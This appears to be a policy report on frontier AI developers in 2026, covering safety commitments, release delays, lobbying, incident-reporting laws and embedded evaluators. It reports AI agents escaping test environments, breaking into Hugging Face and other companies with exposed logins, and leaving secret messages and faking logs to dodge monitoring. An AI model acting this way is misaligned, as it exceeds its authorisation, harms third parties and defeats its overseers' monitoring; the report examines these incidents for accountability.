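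Anthropic's figure for safety computing is more useful as a baseline than as proof of anything. Amodei wrote in September that the company had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. Five days later it put safety's share of computing power at about 6 percent. Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the share was 12 percent for research carried out by AI. Anthropic called both figures conservative because, when computing power served safety and capability equally, it counted that power as capability work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that computing power is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on people than on machines.

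These caveats are reasonable, but 6 percent is still a small share given how Anthropic describes the danger. Rivals have apparently published no comparable figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether a less cautious developer devotes 1 percent or 10 percent to safety. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic said it would expect its measurements to shift if developers coordinated on pacing. This suggests competition affects how much Anthropic now devotes to safety, as the game would predict.

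Staff transfers are harder to explain as publicity, because they take expensive people away from building the next model and colleagues would notice if the transfers never happened. Nolan reported that by November Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. The second group is only about 2 percent of the 5,300 employees mentioned in The Week's *Anthropic*.

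### The promise Anthropic withdrew

In its original safety framework, Anthropic promised to stop building its models if it believed their capabilities had outstripped its ability to control them, according to Sarah Myers West in the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*. West co-directs the institute, a research group critical of the industry. Such a promise could separate careful companies from careless ones, because it burdens a company far more if its safeguards are late than if they are always ready.

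Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they were meant to push companies to build protections quickly. A company that has declared a model unsafe to train without certain protections must build them or halt its own work. Anthropic's promise to pause was always weaker than many people assumed, because the company could end a pause by revising the policy.

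In the February version of its policy, Anthropic separated what it expected to do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. It hoped to advance the industry-wide measures by example and through lobbying, but said it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It feared pausing while careless rivals carried on, but acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Anthropic kept the passage in the August version, a month before Amodei called for the industry to slow down.

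Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's new policy preserves the original goals. Zvi disagrees in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that Anthropic now promises to make a good argument that each model is safe, but also decides what counts as one. He concludes that the company has almost no meaningful commitments left about releases.

Zvi's narrow criticism is convincing. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone, which would have burdened a careless company more than a careful one, and did not replace it with an equally strong promise. Anthropic defends the change as honest, because keeping the promise would have misled people who relied on it if its managers no longer intended to follow through.

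Anthropic's rewrite fits legal self-protection and competitive pressure best. A company concerned only with marketing would have had reason to keep a promise that impressed customers and recruits until it became inconvenient. Sincere believers might also have dropped the promise if they came to think that pausing alone would make the world less safe. But Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with California's SB 53, so it did not have to weaken this one to limit its liability under that law. It may still have worried about claims from investors.

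In November, Anthropic unilaterally delayed its training, although its policy says it cannot commit to doing so. The delay was consistent with the policy because it was voluntary, so the company could resume whenever it liked.

### Four months of Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026, it said the model could find unknown flaws in software and turn them into working attacks with little human help. Anthropic gave selected partners access through its Project Glasswing programme so they could repair important software first. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi called the model the first since GPT-2 that a developer had initially withheld from the public altogether.

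In October Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, published nine criticisms of Anthropic, including its enormous computing contracts, its use of Claude to build Claude and the changes to its safety commitments. He argued that Anthropic's staff would have treated the same conduct at OpenAI as proof of greed. Amodei replied with a list of nine costly decisions. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026) highlighted his disclosure that a model of Mythos's class had been ready in February, four months before the public got one in June, which was a longer delay than outsiders had known about. Amodei said the company had waited for better protections against cyberattacks, and that the delay gave other organisations time to strengthen their defences. He estimated that Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months.

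The size of that lead also made the worst outcome in the release game unlikely, because a company so far ahead can delay alone without falling behind. Mythos led on 17 of the 18 tests Anthropic published results for, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*. It solved 93.9 percent of the problems on one widely used programming test, while the best results from Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini were about 81 percent. Meta released Muse Spark the day after the Mythos announcement, and one independent ranking placed it fourth.

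R&D World also suspected a shortage of computing power. Claude's website had been available 98.73 percent of the time over the previous 90 days, or about 27 hours of downtime. Three days before the Mythos announcement, Anthropic had stopped customers from using ordinary subscriptions with some outside software that ran Claude as an agent. A company short of computing power gains less by offering a large new model to everyone. But a shortage doesn't explain why Anthropic chose customers according to what they would do with Mythos, since Anthropic could have set a very high price and sold the model to whoever paid.

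Nobody outside Anthropic could fully check how dangerous Mythos was. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute pointed out that the company had not compared Mythos with conventional tools for finding software flaws, or said how often Mythos reported flaws that did not exist. Zvi admitted that he was taking Anthropic's word. He thought this was safe because the company had published examples and given access to large technology and security firms, which would soon have noticed an unfounded claim. That is a good reason to believe Mythos was powerful, but these firms couldn't check whether Anthropic had a finished model in February.

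The limited release is consistent with a marketing motive, since it made Mythos sound extraordinary and gave large companies early access. The silence about February is harder to explain that way, because a company that wanted credit for two months of restraint would probably have mentioned it before October. Lawyers might also have advised a delay, because victims of attacks carried out with Mythos could have sued. On balance, the episode is stronger evidence of sincere concern than the withdrawn pledge, but weaker evidence than a delay would have been if a rival had been selling an equally good model.

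The protection was also imperfect. An unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches.

### Pauses at OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI paused some model training after incidents involving its agents. After agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks, Axios reported in August. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September, an agent in a training run got around a restriction on its internet access. OpenAI then paused other training of its most capable models, as well as testing and using them with outside tools, according to Press Trust of India.

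News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU attributed the decision to safety concerns raised by the company's own researchers. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI's decision not to release the new flagship is probably the most expensive in the record for the company that made it. OpenAI had strong reasons to release the model, because it was behind its revenue targets and investors were growing uneasy. If its warnings were only meant to make products sound powerful, it would have released this one. The cost was lower than it might have been because OpenAI had begun selling GPT-6 Astra only that month and still had a new model to offer.

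OpenAI's decision to stop the model is less helpful for choosing among the other explanations, because its researchers and customers had the same interest in stopping it. Leaders who feared losing control of AI would have stopped the model, but so would a lawyer worried about another incident like the one involving Hugging Face. A sales manager might have agreed, since few customers want software that goes beyond its instructions.

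Meta is a useful comparison because its leaders have talked much less about extinction. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. In August Meta had disclosed that a Muse model broke into another company during a cybersecurity test. It blamed a set-up error that had given the model internet access. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Zuckerberg said AI developers should rely on independent evaluators and advisers. Zuckerberg did not conclude that the industry needed to slow down.

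If Meta delays a model without warning of severe risk, a delay alone can't show that a company believes in severe risk. Embarrassing incidents and the prospect of angry customers are evidently enough to cause a delay. The same applies to Anthropic's hold on general releases in November, which the company linked to filters against misuse.

A company can also hold a model back from customers without slowing its research. Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A withheld model can still help its developer build the next one. To address this, Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to help build its successors, and it has also postponed full internal use of one frontier model, according to UNN's *Anthropic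 took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. Safety research is exempt from the wait, and Anthropic decides which research counts, though Tech Trenches points out that the company has not said who checks.

### What Anthropic asked lawmakers for

Lobbying is the best test of the third explanation, since a company that wants rules to burden its rivals has to lobby for them. Anthropic's support for SB 53 in 2025 is weak evidence for that explanation. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* explains that the law spares smaller companies. The law therefore imposed much the same duties on Anthropic as on OpenAI and Google, and if it favored anyone, it favored small competitors.

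Anthropic had shown congressional offices a draft federal bill, which is more revealing because the company did not write it for the public. Politico reported on the draft on 16 October, and the full 37-page text came out three days later. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to stop a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

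Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces a statement in which Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered critics of the bill. Cimino wrote that the draft left out some of what the company wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to turn into legal language. He said Anthropic would change the text to preserve more of the states' role. Zvi replied that companies circulate bills to show what they are asking for, and that Anthropic had asked for too little in this one.

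The draft bill may have been weak because a strong one would have failed, as President Trump had already rejected new rules. Even so, the draft is hard to explain as marketing, and it would have lightened regulation for Anthropic as well as its rivals. It is consistent with Anthropic wanting national rules it can accept. A post summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF* makes older complaints of the same kind, accusing Anthropic of trying to weaken an earlier Californian bill, New York's RAISE Act and European rules, partly by opposing any enforcement before harm had occurred.

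In November, Amodei went further and proposed that every frontier developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. The rule would be hardest on companies whose models do the most research, and Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research. It would also protect a company in the lead from a rival's sudden acceleration. Tech Trenches adds that a small developer trying to reach the frontier would bear the same testing and waiting costs as Anthropic with much less money. The proposal could therefore help or hurt Anthropic, depending on how far ahead it is when a law takes effect.

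### The critics and the companies' replies

Karpf believes that Amodei means what he writes but puts his commercial ambitions first. "He is not worried enough to delay going public," Karpf wrote two months before the listing. He expects Anthropic to revise any proposal that gets in its way, and the withdrawn pledge is a good example. But delaying the listing would have been an odd test of concern about AI, since private companies also race.

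Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who had worked for the companies. Jacob Coxon had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic when he resigned in September. He believed both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. He denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt", according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Leaving a sought-after job two months before a record share sale is a much bigger sacrifice than writing an essay, so his sincerity is hard to doubt. His account also deserves some trust because he worked inside both companies, though one researcher doesn't see every release decision. Several other prominent safety researchers have also broken with Anthropic, Nolan reported.

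Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said in the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as the military use of AI. If she is right, even a sincere warning can benefit the company that issues it.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The nonprofit had also organised the 2023 statement on extinction that many AI executives signed. Signatories of the new statement declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build self-improving AI first, using its reputation for safety to win over investors and employees, weakening its pledges, and lobbying for rules that served its own interests. The signatories included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist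 Judea Pearl, and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and opposes building superintelligence.

Other signatories want AI to advance faster, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. Some also have competing interests. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. The signatories could agree that Anthropic's conduct didn't match its words, but their aims are so different that they probably couldn't agree on what it should have done instead. The charge about weakened pledges is the easiest to confirm, because Anthropic published both versions of its policy. Whether the charge of recklessness holds depends on how dangerous the next models are and what rivals would do if Anthropic stopped.

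The companies have replied mainly by citing their actions. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI's Liz Bourgeois cited its pause in training. Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility* that Amodei pointed to the sacrifices he had listed in October. Amodei later conceded that Anthropic had made many mistakes but said its record supported the overall strategy.

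Rivals have copied at least one practice, as the race to the top predicts. Altman promised within days of the September essay that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. OpenAI would give up much more by copying a longer delay. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its training delay if he is not satisfied by January. If a competitor were selling a clearly better model by then, Anthropic would lose customers as well as time by extending the delay, and a company interested only in appearing careful would probably resume training.

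## Laws that require companies to report risks and incidents

No US law required OpenAI to tell the public that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out that a company that loses Californians' personal data must disclose the breach, but that no comparable duty covered a model that escaped from its developer. The public learned of such incidents in 2026 because a company chose to describe them, a victim noticed or a reporter asked.

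### What voluntary disclosure produced in 2026

OpenAI's technical report dates the break-in to between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face stopped the attack and published an account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day, unaware that its own models had carried out the attack.

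OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned | Delay | What prompted disclosure |
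|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 10 days from the start to OpenAI's account | Hugging Face caught the attack, and OpenAI later traced it to its own tests |
| OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and onto the internet | 26 May | August | Two to three months | OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face attack |
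| OpenAI's agents took over a German website | May | September | More than three months | Reporting by Reuters |
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations | From April | 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest | Anthropic's own announcement, nine days after OpenAI's |
| A Meta model broke into another company | During testing before release | August | Unclear | Meta's own announcement, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's |
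| Google's Gemini models broke into three companies | May | 18 September | 16 to 20 weeks | An inquiry from the Wall Street Journal |

The Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency, and Mission Local describes the German case. Anthropic and Meta made their disclosures only in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's admission may have led them to search their own test records, or made it less embarrassing to admit their own incidents.

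Part of each delay in disclosure may be due to poor monitoring rather than secrecy, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. OpenAI took eight days to notice signs of the Hugging Face attack and two more to announce it.

The table also leaves out undisclosed incidents. When KQED published its article in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had admitted to containment failures. KQED warned that Google, Meta and others might have had failures they had not disclosed. Google's Gemini had broken into three companies two months earlier.

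Companies also decide how much to reveal. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said it ran its tests "in a highly isolated environment". In its August report, the company added that agents had reached the internet on 26 May and that an internal team had noticed around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool had raised another alarm, and the staff on call had advised that the test could continue.

OpenAI released these details gradually. Its president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions two days after the first announcement, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). On 28 July the company said its models had also used exposed login details for four accounts on other services. The full report followed on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research published an independent study of the agents' behaviour, but Mission Local found that the two groups had agreed not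 to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem.

Still, OpenAI's report explains the attack step by step over about 30 pages, in far more detail than any of the laws below would have required the company to make public.

### The main rules side by side

| Rule | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who sees it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Deaths or injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain deception by a model | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
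| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers whose models have a link to New York | A "critical safety incident", as in California | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one has occurred; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation; large developers only |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
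| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Nobody | The Act bans misleading claims but creates no duty to report AI incidents | None | – | Usually an order to stop, with fines for breaking it |
| SEC rule on cyber incidents (2023) | Listed companies | A material cyber incident | Four business days after the company judges it material | Everyone | SEC penalties and investors' lawsuits |

The penalties vary more than the deadlines. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion, and 3 percent of that is about $1 billion, a thousand times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

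### California's four kinds of incident

The text of California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person is injured or dies as a result
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes injury or death
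- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody was hurt, and nobody has claimed $1 billion in damage. KQED reported that the law also excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

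That second reason is doubtful, because the exclusion covers only a test "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI's test measured hacking. According to Mission Local, METR's report found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. If they did this to hide from OpenAI's monitoring, the exclusion would not apply. The state would still have to show that the deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, so its conclusion is defensible but open to challenge.

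A developer that must report an incident can do so in one paragraph. The form requires the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file confidential reports through the state's reporting page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, so Hugging Face could have filed one itself.

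The public cannot obtain these reports through records requests. Legislators may receive them, possibly with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027, the office must publish an annual summary without naming the companies. So few companies train frontier models that the office may have to omit many details to keep them anonymous.

This secrecy makes the law hard to judge. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

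SB 53 also requires large developers to send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the state, normally every three months. This could cover a research model that the company never plans to sell, like the main model involved in the attack in the Hugging Face case. But developers write these assessments themselves, and a developer can report a low risk in good faith shortly before an accident.

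Employees might tell the state what a company leaves out. The law protects staff who report a specific and substantial danger, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs a package server and notices an intruder may not qualify. General whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations.

### False statements about catastrophic risk

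SB 53 bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For large developers only, it also bans such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Only California's attorney general can sue to enforce these bans, so a misled customer or a rival cannot sue under them.

OpenAI's description of a "highly isolated environment" shows how hard a case would be to win. The description appeared eight weeks after agents had first reached the internet from one of the company's research environments. The attorney general would have to show that the phrase concerned catastrophic risk rather than ordinary security, and that it misled people in an important way. OpenAI could probably defend itself successfully by replying that it had disclosed the escape in the same announcement, was still investigating and wrote in good faith.

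A specific false claim would be easier to challenge. If a developer falsely claimed to have tested whether a model could help with biological weapons, the attorney general could check the claim against the test records. The ban therefore gives companies the same reason to be vague as securities law does, although SB 53 partly offsets this by requiring large developers to publish frameworks and risk summaries.

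### What OpenAI asked California to change

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor for behaviour that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. This requirement would cover the attack on Hugging Face and probably the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google. It might not cover a model that broke only into its developer's own systems, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked anyone else.

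On 3 August Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, called for a law that would require AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. He also wants the companies to publish records of what engineers asked and what the agents did. Such records would let outsiders check a company's account, but they could also show criminals how an attack worked.

The Next Web also quotes a Business Insider writer who cynically reads OpenAI's proposal as a way to advertise how well its unreleased models can hack and then take credit for slowing them down. The proposal would have done OpenAI little harm, since it had already described the attack in public. But a permanent reporting duty would also cover incidents that OpenAI might prefer to keep quiet, such as the one involving the German website. OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, and Politico doubted that the changes could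 pass in time.

### A shorter deadline in New York

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought some key definitions into line with California's law but gave companies 72 hours to report incidents, compared with California's 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws use the same computing threshold to define a frontier model and the same revenue threshold to define a large developer. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. That should include every widely sold chatbot but might leave out a research model that runs elsewhere.

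The two states' deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days run from the discovery of an incident. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, New York's 72 hours start when a company decides that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. A company therefore cannot postpone the New York deadline by delaying that decision.

New York also keeps the reports out of public records, and its first annual summary is not due until 2028, so the shorter deadline will help officials long before it helps anyone else. If New York interprets its definition as narrowly as California interpreted its own, the law would still not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The new office can make rules and must consider recommending changes, so it could at least push for a wider definition.

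### Europe and models that nobody sells

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose a systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Serious harm to one person's health can be enough, a much lower threshold than the 50 victims in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

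The voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A company that signs it should send a first report within 2 days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. Meta still has to obey the Act but has not accepted these deadlines.

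The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's incident-reporting duties begin when a company places a model on the market, so a developer could use its most dangerous model only internally and not have to report incidents involving it. OpenAI said the main attacker in the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model it never intended to release.

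However, the gap may not have covered all of this attack. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and OpenAI distinguished it from the unreleased model. If customers in Europe could already buy Sol, the AI Office could argue that OpenAI had to report Sol's role in the attack. OpenAI could answer that four stolen code repositories do not amount to serious harm to property. The Act as adopted gave the Commission power to fine such companies only from 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack, so OpenAI risked little by taking the narrower view of its duty to report.

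### Investigations after the event

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads its customers about safety. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that could affect the decision to buy. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive, and good faith is no defence, unlike in California.

The Federal Trade Commission can act before a disaster. In 2002 it settled a case against Microsoft over security promises for Passport, a sign-in service, without alleging that anyone had broken in. It could use the same approach against a developer that sells a model to hospitals as "tested against misuse" without running the tests. It would have a much harder time acting against an executive's essay about human extinction, because the essay doesn't make a specific promise to a buyer.

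An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The FTC can demand internal documents, which could show when each company learned of its incidents.

States are looking for similar evidence. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the attack. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, weeks after 15 states had told the company to preserve its documents. Members of Congress also demanded records, with little success. Investigators can learn more from a subpoena than from a short incident report, but they must first know that an incident happened.

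### Reporting incidents to investors

Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* that AI incidents should trigger a public filing, as serious cyber incidents already do. Listed companies use Form 8-K to announce important events between their regular reports. Since 2023, they have had to use it to describe any cyber incident they judge material, within four business days of making that judgment. They must also explain in their annual reports how they manage cyber risk.

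The proposal would add an AI item to Form 8-K, a standing section on AI to the annual report, and SEC guidance on which incidents are material. Companies would report incidents that meaningfully affect their operations, customers, legal compliance or finances. Examples include a model that misprices loans, a long outage, and the loss of another company's model that a product depends on. A bank that uses AI would therefore have at least as much to report as the model's developer.

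To show the need, they collected 7,856 AI-related filings on Form 8-K by 1,741 companies, made between November 2022 and September 2025. An AI model classified the tone of the 7,440 filings with enough text:

| Tone | Filings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 4,952 | 66.6% |
| Negative | 1,367 | 18.4% |
| Neutral | 1,121 | 15.1% |

Safety problems rarely appeared. This suggests that companies prefer to share good news, but the form also contributes to the result because it requires them to announce important contracts and financial results, and few AI contracts sound like bad news. The figures also can't show how many material incidents companies left out, because nobody has a complete list of incidents.

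### How well the cyber rule worked

Strauss and colleagues write that the SEC's 2023 cyber rule "seems to have worked", with faster and more comparable reports and more spending on security. But their source is the rule itself, which describes the effects the SEC expected and cannot show whether they occurred.

Companies did file, but some used the new item for incidents they had not judged material. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC's corporation finance division, asked them to report such incidents under a different item so that investors would not mistake them for material ones. Companies had evidently preferred to report too early rather than too late. Early reports are useful to investors unless there are so many that the important filings become hard to find.

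In November 2023, a month before the SEC's incident reporting rule took effect, the ransomware gang ALPHV complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had not disclosed the gang's attack. In 2025, five banking associations asked the SEC to withdraw the rule, arguing among other things that it gave extortionists extra leverage and could expose companies before they had repaired their systems.

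To guard against this, the rule lets a company leave out technical details that would hinder its response, and it lets the US attorney general delay a filing that would endanger national security or public safety. An AI rule would need similar safeguards. OpenAI's agents had exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a program that many other companies use, and describing those flaws publicly before the maker had fixed them would have helped attackers. OpenAI reported one such flaw to the maker privately on 6 July. In a filing, a company could disclose that its agents had escaped and reached outside systems without explaining how.

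Companies are less likely to use boilerplate in an incident report than in a list of risks, because they have to describe something that happened on a particular date. An annual AI section would be more prone to boilerplate. Most companies already write about AI risk in general terms, and they would keep doing so in a new section unless the SEC challenged vague answers.

The investor test is a more serious limitation for severe risk. Alphabet could conclude that breaking into three small companies would not matter to its shareholders, and it might well be right. Since materiality depends partly on a company's size, the largest developers would report the fewest incidents. California and New York, by contrast, exclude a fall in share value, the loss that matters most to the SEC, from the property damage that counts towards a catastrophe.

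The proposal doesn't cover private companies, including OpenAI until it lists. Under a 2012 law, a company can have up to 2,000 shareholders of record before it must report publicly, provided fewer than 500 of them are ordinary rather than wealthy or professional investors. An investment vehicle with many backers counts as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues would count each backer and require a company to register once it had raised perhaps $1 billion privately. Anthropic has listed since they wrote, which closed part of this gap, and a listing by OpenAI would close more.

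### The Hugging Face attack under each deadline

OpenAI disclosed the attack the day after it identified its own models as the attackers, sooner than any of these laws would have required. The delay came earlier, when its staff saw the warning signs but did not recognise what they meant. The table shows when a first report would have been due under each law if the duty to report had started on each of three dates. It assumes that each law covered the event, that New York's law was already in force, and that OpenAI was publicly listed and immediately judged the event material.

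| Start of the deadline | New York, 72 hours | SEC rule, four business days | EU code, 5 days | California, 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May: an internal team sees agents reaching the internet | 29 May | 1 June | 31 May | 10 June |
| 5 July: OpenAI finds that agents have taken over its package server | 8 July | 9 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 20 July: OpenAI connects its models to the attack | 23 July | 24 July | 25 July | 4 August |

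In this case, the definition of an incident matters more than the number of days allowed for reporting it. If escapes from a test environment had counted, a report would have been due a month before the break-in began on 11 July, even under California's slow deadline. If only the takeover of the server had counted, every deadline except California's would have fallen before the break-in. If the days were counted from 20 July, all four deadlines would have fallen after the break-in began.

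An earlier report might not have prevented the attack. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services review a report and pass it to other agencies, but does not let the office stop a test. Hugging Face could have protected itself only if someone had warned it. It would have had reason to take a warning seriously, because on 26 May OpenAI's agents had already used six exposed logins to create a repository on its platform.

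A duty to report every escape could also overwhelm a small office with accounts of minor mistakes, such as agents opening the wrong web page. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". A narrower rule could require a report whenever a model uses login details without permission. That would have covered the events of 26 May, once OpenAI discovered them, and Gemini's guessed passwords, but not most harmless mistakes.

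## Auditors, embedded evaluators and boards

Amodei concedes that Anthropic chooses what to put in its safety reports and what to leave out. Every developer makes the same choice in its system cards and risk reports, and readers can rarely tell whether an omission matters. A false statement can bring a penalty, but only if someone discovers it. In his November essay, as quoted by Zvi, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

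Checking a developer's claims about training requires access to its records. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, draws a comparison with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Likewise, a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

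### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access like an employee's. Amodei promised on 12 September to admit some of these evaluators, and six days later Anthropic named the first, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that embedded evaluators could watch models in training and verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments. It added that their access and reporting had no standards yet, and that there was no settled way to fund them.

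Faculty is not very independent. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, although Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The two companies also have a joint business group, announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation partnership, more than 100 AI researchers published an open letter on independence. They asked that evaluators not be owned or governed by frontier developers, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and do no other significant business with the developers, a condition Accenture does not meet.

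The nonprofit METR is in a stronger position. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public, but cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

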